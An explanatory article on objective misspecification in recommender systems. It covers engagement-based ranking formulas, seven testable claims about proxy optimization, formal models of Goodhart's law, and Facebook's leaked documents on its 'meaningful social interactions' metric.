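# Objective misspecification in recommender systems: what the evidence shows about optimizing a proxy

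## How a recommender's objective is built and which claims are tested

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user from a collection too large to browse. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X select and rank posts and videos largely by predicted engagement, which is how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Engagement is convenient to use because almost every item on the screen yields some evidence of it within seconds, but few people want it for its own sake. Users want a feed that was worth opening, and companies want long-term revenue. These are targets, things that someone wants to increase but cannot measure directly. Engagement is a proxy, the measured quantity that a platform optimizes in place of a target. Objective misspecification means optimizing a proxy that leaves out part of the target or gives part of it the wrong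 weight.

Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, often cite social media feeds as proof that optimizing a proxy goes wrong at scale. They have a similar worry about reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's outputs during training. But "goes wrong" can mean at least seven things, some nearly trivial and some very hard to show. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a recommender works.

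### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Scoring every post for every user would take too much computation for any platform. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a naive attempt would be millions of times slower than an optimized one. Platforms therefore narrow the pool of posts in stages. Meta's engineers describe four stages for Instagram's Explore page in *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023): retrieval, two rounds of ranking, and a final reranking.

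Retrieval gathers candidates with little computation. X (2026) lists two sources in the documentation for its May 2026 code release: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from everywhere else that resemble what the user has engaged with before. For the second source, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and anything from a blocked account. The early rounds leave only 100 items on Instagram Explore, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, and about 500 posts on Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

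A larger model then estimates the probability of each kind of engagement for each remaining post. X's model predicts fifteen actions, including unwelcome ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. Narayanan summarizes the logic as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions are rough because people are hard to predict. In 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

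Fifteen probabilities do not make an order, so the platform needs a value model, a formula that combines them into one score per post. X's version is a plain weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The weights on blocking, muting and reporting are negative. Meta's formula for Explore, which *Instagram Explore* reproduces from the company's 2023 post, has the same structure, with weights on clicks and likes and a deduction for the probability that the user will ask to see less. Meta describes the resulting score as an "approximation of the value that each media brings to a user", which makes it a proxy for that value.

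An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Take two posts, and let a like be worth 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Post A ranks first at a weight of 5, and post B ranks first at 30. The order flips at 7.5, where both score 0.275. Only the weight has changed, not the posts or the user, and the predictions could be perfectly accurate in both cases. A bad recommendation can come from a bad prediction or from a correct prediction of the wrong thing, and only the latter is misspecification. Facebook's leaked documents on ranking, discussed later, show that a weight of 30 is plausible.

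In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. X had therefore boosted the reply predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends. Bier said ragebait fell sharply, but the post, as quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), includes no data, and Engadget's writer had noticed no improvement.

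Recommenders apply rules about quality and variety after scoring posts. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears, adjusts scores for posts from outside the user's network, and makes a final check for spam and gore. A further X release in August 2026 includes the filters for problematic content, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. Facebook tries to avoid showing several videos in a row. Platforms can also include quality in the score itself. Meta asks some users whether a post was "worth your time", predicts the answer for other posts, and combines that prediction with its other predictions, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*.

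In the invented example, suppose post B has a 0.02 chance of drawing a "see less" and post A a 0.001 chance, and each "see less" has a weight of −30. If comments keep their weight of 30, B's score drops to 0.35 and A's to 0.47, so A ranks first again.

"Ranks by engagement" is therefore shorthand. The best public account of what ranking formulas contain is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. According to the paper, the core of a ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions, but the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Any comparison between "the algorithm" and a simpler feed tests all of those terms at once.

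### How platforms choose the weights

No theory gives the right weight for a comment. Platforms adjust the weights by trial, and often, so a finding about a feed is specific to the weights in use that month. Twitter published its weights in 2023 and had updated the file once by the time Narayanan analysed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026), by the commentator Peter Mick, reports that X's weight for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. The weight for a like was 0.708, so on this reading of the code one expected "not interested" cancels nearly 79 expected likes.

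Platforms usually test a weight with a randomized experiment, or A/B test. Software randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and analysts compare the two groups' averages. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. A holdout is a longer experiment in which a random group of users stays on an older or simpler version, sometimes for years, while everyone else gets the updates.

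The method assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have. If a new weight leads creators to make angrier posts, users in both groups see them, and the change does not show up in the comparison. Narayanan argues that the same is true of collective harms. Damage to an election also affects the comparison group, so even an experiment lasting years may not detect it.

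To compare effects on outcomes measured in different units, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people ordinarily differ. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has an SD of 2 points, a new feed that raises the average by 0.1 points has an effect of 0.05 SD, enough to move someone from the median to about the 52nd percentile. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance, compared with about 63 for an effect of 0.5 SD.

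Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects this small are hard to detect, so a study of a few hundred people that finds no effect is weak evidence either way. A small average can also hide a larger effect on some users. A 1% average change, for example, may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

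### Four things "maximize" can mean

The workshop paper groups the signals that platforms measure by source. Engagement is an action that a user takes on an item. Retention is a user's active choice to come back, which platforms track with counts such as daily active users. A quality metric scores an item for something like toxicity or spam, and the score is the same for every user. Item-level surveys ask about one post ("is this item informative?"), while user-level surveys ask about the whole experience or the person's general attitudes. User controls are settings such as "see less like this". Survey questions typically go to a random sample, whereas likes and controls reflect only the people who choose to use them, and a small minority provides much of that feedback.

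Any of these can serve as an objective, at more than one level. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. The right-hand column below adds how misspecification can enter at each.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics | How it can miss the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | The aims of a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts | The goal omits something that users or society value |
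| Holdout goal | Whether 6 to 12 months of work paid off, against a holdout group | Change in views, daily users, quality | Effects that also reach the holdout group, or that come later, do not count |
| Launch metric | Whether a feature ships, after a test of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality | Quick gains count and slow losses do not |
| Value model | Which post goes on top | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Wrong weights, or no prediction at all for something that matters |

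An error at one level can go unnoticed at the others. A value model may do very well on a two-week launch metric while slowly driving users away. Facebook found a similar effect from extra notifications when it ran one test for a year.

Cunningham and colleagues explain why even a company that has settled on retention as its goal cannot easily work out which weights increase it. Experiments on retention must be large and long, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Past data are plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that analysts don't fully observe, which biases estimates based on those data.

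The levels also help clarify the dispute over whether Facebook aimed to increase the time people spend on the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has denied before Congress that this was ever the goal. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* cites in response the company's financial filings, which for years warned investors that lower engagement could significantly harm revenue. The filings are good evidence that the company gains from engagement, but they do not establish which metric was used at which level. A firm can rank by predicted engagement without ever naming time spent as a company goal.

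### Whose target?

The user's target is their considered interest, meaning what they would want from the feed on reflection. Engagement can miss it because so much engagement is automatic. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots, because the speaker does not look like the stereotype of a medical expert, and lingers on an angry video that they later regret watching. Stated preferences, or what users say when asked, come closer to considered interest but are also an imperfect measure of it. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differ significantly.

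The company's target is long-run revenue. For this, engagement is a much better proxy, because engaged users tend to return and see more advertisements.

Society's interest includes effects on people who never open the app. A false story about an election can harm them even when the company gains a visit and the user who reads the story enjoys it and feels no worse off.

A proxy can therefore match one target but not another. In "Is Ranking Good?", an internal Facebook presentation from May 2018, an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. The employee also argued that ranking made friendship on the site less meaningful and discouraged personal sharing. Cameron and colleagues report that other employees disagreed in the comments, and the document is more one person's argument than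 a finding. If the argument is right, ranking served the company's target but failed to serve part of the users'.

Not every such case is misspecification. Edelson notes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds and that the best choices for safety are sometimes not the most profitable. In those cases, the proxy may be producing what the company wants, and the problem is a conflict of interest. If the company would change its ranking for its own sake once it knew the full effects, the objective was misspecified even for the company, and better measurement should help. If it wouldn't, better measurement will change little until somebody changes the incentives. Many real cases are probably a mixture. The distinction is important for the alignment argument, which mainly concerns optimizers that miss the target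 of the people who built them.

### The seven claims

The *gap claim*, the most modest, is that the proxy and the target rank some items differently. Researchers can test it by asking users to rate posts and comparing the ratings with predicted engagement for the same posts. Near-perfect agreement, after allowing for noise in the survey answers, would count against the claim. Such agreement is unlikely because almost any proxy has some gap, so the interesting question is how big the gap is and for which posts.

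A gap between the proxy and the target may do no harm, since users will not notice it if the two disagree only on posts that would never reach the top of a feed. The *selection claim* is that ranking by the proxy shows users more of the items on which the two disagree. Testing it requires a comparison feed for the same user, such as a chronological one. The claim is supported if the ranked feed has a larger share of posts that score high on engagement and low on the target, and weakened if the share is about the same in both feeds.

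Cunningham and colleagues warn against studying only the posts that users saw. When a platform ranks on both quality and engagement, a low-quality post gets into the feed only if its predicted engagement is high. Quality and engagement will then look negatively correlated among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

The next claim, the *reversal claim* or overoptimization, is that past some point, optimizing the proxy further lowers the target in absolute terms. This is much stronger than the claim that the target rises less than it could have. The natural way to test it is to increase the weight on predicted engagement in several steps and measure the target at each one. A rise followed by a fall supports the claim, while a continued rise or a plateau counts against it over the range tested. An experiment with only two versions can show that one is worse, but not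 how the target changes as the weight increases.

The *producer-response claim* is that people who make content change it to score well on the proxy. Testing it requires data on what creators post, before any ranking is applied. The claim gains support if a platform raises the weight on comments and publishers start writing more posts that provoke comments, while publishers who do not depend on that platform show no such change. A shift in which posts get distributed, with no change in supply, would count against it. Experiments that assign viewers to different feeds are nearly useless for this test because creators write for both groups at once. X evidently expects some gaming. Mick found labels in its code, new in November 2026, for posts that push people to reply, with a note that such posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active.

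The *user-change claim* is that the system changes users' preferences in ways that make the proxy easier to raise. It is easily confused with ordinary learning, in which the feed narrows because the system finds out what a user already liked. A good test would randomly assign users to different feeds and measure their preferences outside those feeds. Evidence for the claim would be a lasting shift in preferences that makes users' responses easier to predict or provoke. The claim fails if only the feed changes, or if preferences shift without making engagement easier to raise.

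The *capability claim* is that a stronger optimizer makes the loss from a given proxy larger. "Loss" here means the gap between what users (or the company, or society) got and what the best possible ranking would have given them. That gap can widen while the target itself is still rising, so the capability claim can be true where the reversal claim is false. A proper test keeps the weights fixed, improves only the predictions or the pool of candidates, and checks whether the loss grows. Platforms rarely run such a test, because they tend to change models and weights together.

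Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) begins with a version of the claim that a feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading behaviour. The study it describes compared two feeds for each of 715 X users. This comparison provides evidence about selection, but the study did not vary the strength of the algorithm.

The last claim, the *repair claim*, is that adding better measurements of the target to the objective reduces the divergence. To test this, a platform might include predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey in its value model and give the new version to a random group of users. Better survey answers would be only partial evidence, because the survey is now part of the proxy. A gain on a measure of the target that the system did not optimize, such as a different question put to the same users months later,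 would be stronger evidence. The claim would be weaker if the survey score rose while the independent measure stayed flat, or if creators learned to make posts that people rate as worthwhile but soon forget.

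## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimized

When a platform optimizes a proxy that differs from its target, the target may keep rising, level off or fall. Mathematical models show what would have to be true of the content, the users and the errors in the proxy for each outcome to occur, but they cannot establish which one occurred on Facebook or YouTube.

### Leaving features out of the proxy

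In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer whose target depends on n features of the world and whose proxy depends on only k of them. The designer benefits from more of any feature, but every feature uses some of a limited resource and has a lower bound. An optimizer then raises the proxy as far as the resource allows.

The paper's example is a recommender. The designer's target is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which combines the interests of the company, its users and society. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The best feed has 5 units of each feature, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero, the optimizer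 ends with about 7.1 units of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, the target rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two features the proxy contained.

In general, if the optimization settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. Suppose diversity, which the proxy omits, were still above its minimum. The optimizer could then raise the proxy by cutting diversity slightly and using the freed resource to increase revenue, so the state would not be final.

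Hitting a lower bound may do little harm if the omitted features hardly matter or their minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of the target, the set of states that reach that level and that the resource allows, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough move in any direction either exhausts the resource or makes things worse than the chosen level. This condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, meaning that optimization eventually pushes the target down to any given level, however low, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

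Both theorems assume that the optimizer can trade any feature for any other, which a platform may not be able to do. If variety keeps people watching, ranking by watch time will preserve some variety even though the formula doesn't include it.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the first theorem but doubts that compactness explains when optimization backfires. His example has two features, x and y. The target is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is

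2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y at least 0.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 for someone who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a gain of 0.25 for someone who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one person loses and the other gains.

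The lower bound on y matters as much as the starting point. If y could fall to −1, the optimizer would end with a total of about 3.3, so the start at (2, 2) would also lead to a loss. If y could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7. The theorem on unlimited loss describes what happens as such bounds get lower, but it doesn't establish where they actually lie.

Whether the reversal claim holds also depends on the route the optimizer takes, even when the proxy, start and end point are the same. From (2, 2) there is spare resource, so an optimizer could first raise x to 4 while leaving y alone. The total would climb to 6 and then drop to 4.25 as y fell to zero. If the optimizer instead moved in a straight line to the same end point, the total would rise slowly all the way. Both routes end with a higher total than they started with, so finding that the total fell from its peak does not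 show that it fell below its starting value.

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes any target with a limit on how bad things can get. Squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function changes neither the order of the states nor the corner where the optimizer ends up, yet compactness now fails. He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: wherever the target is at its feasible maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best state.
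- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at the bound is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy then ends in a loss compared with doing nothing.

Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, while Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because he thinks the world is already somewhat well-rounded. That is more plausible for a decent feed than for a poor one, and an incomplete proxy may still improve a poor feed. His results concern only the final state and don't show how soon a loss would occur. A ranking formula with hundreds of terms, including some for quality, may stay far from the final state.

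In this example, omitting a feature does much more harm than giving one the wrong weight. If the proxy were 2x + y, which counts x twice as heavily as it should, the optimizer would end near (3.74, 2.74), with a total of 6.47. That is 0.17 below the best possible total, whereas omitting y leaves the total 2.40 below it. Neth notes that the theorems cover proxies that omit features but not proxies that misweight them, so they apply to a value model only to the extent that it has no term for something that matters.

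Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also argue that a designer can repair a proxy by repeatedly replacing it so that it always contains the features that currently add most to the target per unit of resource. Each step improves the target if the steps are small enough and the optimizer wastes nothing. If the optimizer can also hold all other features constant, a proxy that pairs the most and least valuable features at each step leads to the best state. Neth replies that a designer who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping when the target starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. Even that is difficult to know when harm arrives late or has several possible causes.

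### Error in the proxy

A proxy that omits nothing can still contain error. Let each post's score equal its target value plus an error that is unrelated to the target, and let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and the same variance. The expected target for a post with score m is then

E[target | score = m] = m × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error)) = m / 2.

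A post that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2. The other 2 points are, on average, error, because ranking by score favours posts whose errors raise their scores. Selected posts therefore tend to fall short of their scores, but a higher score still predicts a higher target value. A post that scores 6 has an expected target value of 3.

The capability claim can hold here even though the reversal claim fails. Suppose a platform shows the top 10% of posts by score. Their average target value is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the top 10% by the target itself. If the pool grows tenfold and the platform shows the same number of posts, it shows the top 1%, and the figures are 1.88 and 2.67. Users get better posts, but the loss widens from 0.51 to 0.78 standard deviations. Better predictions of engagement shrink the loss in this model, because the posts shown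 improve while the best possible ranking stays the same. "A stronger optimizer" can therefore mean a larger pool or better predictions, which have opposite effects on the loss.

Errors in an engagement score are probably not independent of the target, since a post can draw comments because of the very qualities that users dislike. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, keep the normal distributions but let the target and the error be correlated. For a high cut-off m, the expected target of the selected items is then roughly

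m × (Var(target) + Cov) / (Var(target) + Var(error) + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of the target and the error. If the target varies more than the error, the multiplier is positive and stricter selection always helps. If the error varies more and tends to be high where the target is low, the multiplier can be negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, so raising the proxy lowers the expected target from the very beginning. Neither case has a turning point, because the relationship is a straight line. A rise followed by a fall needs some other distribution.

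Optimizing a proxy can fail to improve the target if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that the error is independent of the target and that every item whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off is selected. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected target value of the selected items returns to the average of all items as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

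Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are excellent, with a target value of 10, and the rest are worth 0. The proxy scores each post at its target value, except that an error unrelated to quality adds 100 to the scores of 100 posts. A cut-off of 5 selects about 1,100 posts with an average value of 9.1. A cut-off of 50 selects only the 100 posts with the error, and their expected value is 0.01, the same as that of a post picked at random. Similarly, when error is heavy-tailed, the posts with very high scores are most likely to be extremely lucky ones, whatever their quality. If the error follows a bell curve, they are more likely to be both fairly good and fairly lucky.

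"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because independent error can remove all the benefit of selection but cannot make the selected posts worse on average than randomly chosen ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar result when the target lies between 0 and 1 and the score's error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection gets stricter, the expected target rises, then falls sharply towards its level without selection. They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and target, selecting fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By that rule, a feed that shows 10 of 500 candidates, the top 2%, would need a correlation of about 0.9998, which no engagement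 measure is likely to have. But the rule depends on the distributions. When the target also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, strict selection works very well.

Selecting on a proxy can do worse than picking at random only if the proxy's error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the target but has heavier tails where the target is lower. Very strict selection then finds the worst items, and the expected target falls without limit. In a case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low targets, and the target falls towards its minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight is not a general measure of danger. Kwa and colleagues point out that even light-tailed error that averages zero does not guarantee that strict selection will find good items. If a score is exact for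 very good and very bad items but noisy for middling ones, strict selection yields almost nothing but middling items whose scores were raised by error. For a feed, the relationship between engagement and value among the very highest-scoring posts would be important, and their overall correlation is a poor guide to it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

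*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection of lucky errors described above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone, and suggests using Bayesian statistics to discount a high score according to how unreliable it is. In a feed, discounting helps only where some scores are noisier than others, as they are for new posts with little history, because halving every score leaves the order of posts unchanged.

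*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the target. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. On a video platform, twenty minutes of viewing may indicate more enjoyment than five, but ten hours may indicate something else. Data from ordinary sessions contain few such cases, so they provide little evidence of what very long viewing indicates.

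*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the target, or alters the relationship between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that a language model's informative answers may be both longer and better, but choosing longer answers does not produce better ones. Similarly, a platform that prompts users to comment will get more comments on the same posts.

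An optimizer can also change what it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate designers who use a test to choose among 100,000 recommendation algorithms. The test underestimates how much past viewing shifts what a user asks for. Test results had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction, but the algorithm with the best test result scored 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

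*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. The usual example, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A publisher who begs for comments to get traffic is doing much the same. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from attaching an existing agenda to whatever the metric favours, as when a political campaign presents its message as outrage. Removing payments to creators might discourage the publisher but would not stop the campaign.

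### Users who do what they do not want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only goal is to benefit its users, but which has to infer what they want from what they do. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

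Each user in the model has a deliberate self, whose utility is the target, and an impulsive self. The user sees one item at a time. An item is worth v on average to the deliberate self, and costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. After each item, the deliberate self wants to continue with probability q and is otherwise finished. Even then, the impulsive self may carry on to the next item, with probability p each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. For a user who visits,

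expected items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The deliberate self foresees all this and stays away if the expected utility is negative. In the table, W = 1 and q = 0.5. An item's value stays at 3 in one column and rises with moreishness in the other, because content that is hard to put down is often also enjoyable.

| Moreishness p | Items per session, if the user visits | Utility if v = 3 | Utility if v = 3 + 2p |
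|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | Stays away | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | Stays away | Stays away |

If value is fixed, utility falls from the start while sessions get longer. If value rises with moreishness, utility increases and then falls, as in the reversal claim. In both cases, the engagement-maximizing platform raises p until the user gains nothing from visiting and a slight further increase would make the user quit. Up to that point engagement only rises, as it would if the content were getting better and users wanted more of it.

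This result depends on a supply of ever more moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best utility possible. They also prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, either it is more moreish, or it holds the deliberate self's interest for longer but offers less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

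Retention is a slightly better proxy than session length. If users were identical, they would all keep visiting as long as they gained anything, so the number of daily users would stay flat until it collapsed. If users differed, some would leave earlier and the decline would be more gradual. Surveys provide more information, because a platform can use them to check whether satisfaction rises with session length. If it rises and then falls, Kleinberg and colleagues would suspect content that is valuable but also highly moreish. Even a survey with too few answers to rank individual posts could therefore help a platform decide how far to trust its engagement data.

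### What the models predict for the seven claims

The gap claim is an assumption in all of these models, and most of the other claims follow only under extra conditions. The producer-response claim requires a model with creators, and only the adversarial variant includes them. The user-change claim has the least support. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users have fixed preferences but still have long sessions they regret and then suddenly quit. Neither behaviour is therefore evidence that a feed has changed what anyone wants. Models in which a recommender learns to shift preferences, discussed later, have to explicitly include the possibility that preferences change.

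| Claim | Models that predict it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | None; all assume it | The proxy omits features, contains error or reflects impulse |
| Selection | Independent error; Kleinberg and colleagues | Errors vary between posts, or the pool contains moreish content of little value |
| Reversal, below the peak | Kwa and colleagues; El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Kleinberg and colleagues | Error has a much heavier tail than the target, or value rises with moreishness but too slowly to make up for the lost time |
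| Reversal, below the start | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell; Neth | Omitted features can fall low enough, or Actual Balance holds |
| Producer response | Adversarial variant in Manheim and Garrabrant | Creators gain from a high score and can raise it without raising the target |
| User change | None by itself; El-Mhamdi and Hoang build in drifting tastes | Past recommendations alter later preferences in a way that raises the proxy |
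| Capability | Normal error; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The pool grows, or optimization continues after the target has peaked; better predictions alone can shrink the loss |
| Repair | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell; Kleinberg and colleagues | The platform can measure the omitted features, or surveys reveal where engagement and utility part |

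## Facebook's leaked documents on ranking for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook changed what its News Feed optimized, and for the next three years its employees wrote to each other about the results. Some of what they wrote is public because Frances Haugen, a product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a public archive at Harvard with more than 800 of these documents, dating from 2016 onwards. Many are screenshots of conversations on the company's internal discussion board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*.

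The leaked documents are good evidence of how the ranking worked, what employees knew and what the company measured, but much weaker evidence of how large any effect was. Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to quote, and a typical post gives a result in one line with a link that only employees can open. The published set is also missing two parts of a series explaining the new metric, which Cameron and colleagues left out because they contained sensitive information.

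### How Facebook chose the weights

Comments, likes and reshares all declined during 2017, and people's posts about their own lives had been declining for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz quote a data scientist who admitted in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out ordinary people.

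Zuckerberg said Facebook would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being, even though he expected people to spend less time on the site. Inside the company, staff also worried that users who stopped interacting would eventually leave. "Meaningful social interactions", or MSI, was therefore a single proxy for both user well-being and user retention.

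MSI was a points system. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports these values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they put at 5 or 30. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger could therefore earn 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

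The team had little more than a month to settle these numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The team also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts people wrote as a result. Some of the weight on a comment therefore reflects its effect on the person who receives it. That is a sensible way to get people posting again, but it is weak evidence of whether a third person will be glad to see the exchange in their feed. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the note didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

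A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests of MSI at various strengths before launch. Comparing the results at different strengths would test the reversal claim, but she did not give them.

By the company's measures, MSI worked for about a year. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 note in which researchers listed time in the News Feed among the measures that rose. The two news reports may be describing different comparisons, but nobody can check this without the underlying analyses.

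The gains were also uneven. By April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions, so by that measure the proxy had stopped serving even the company's own target.

### Interaction further down the chain

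The new ranking included a component called "downstream MSI." It raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people other than the viewer would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares.

Predicted downstream comments could dominate a post's score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ana has a 1% chance of commenting on a post, which is worth 0.3 points at 30 points per comment. She also has a 2% chance of resharing it to 200 people, each with a 3% chance of commenting. The expected number of downstream comments is 0.02 × 200 × 0.03 = 0.12, worth 3.6 points. Predicted comments from people Ana may not know then add twelve times as many points as her own predicted comment, so the post could appear at the top of her feed even if she dislikes it.

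Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which are reshares shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In spring 2020 the company cut back downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests of the change had reduced the spread of false content.

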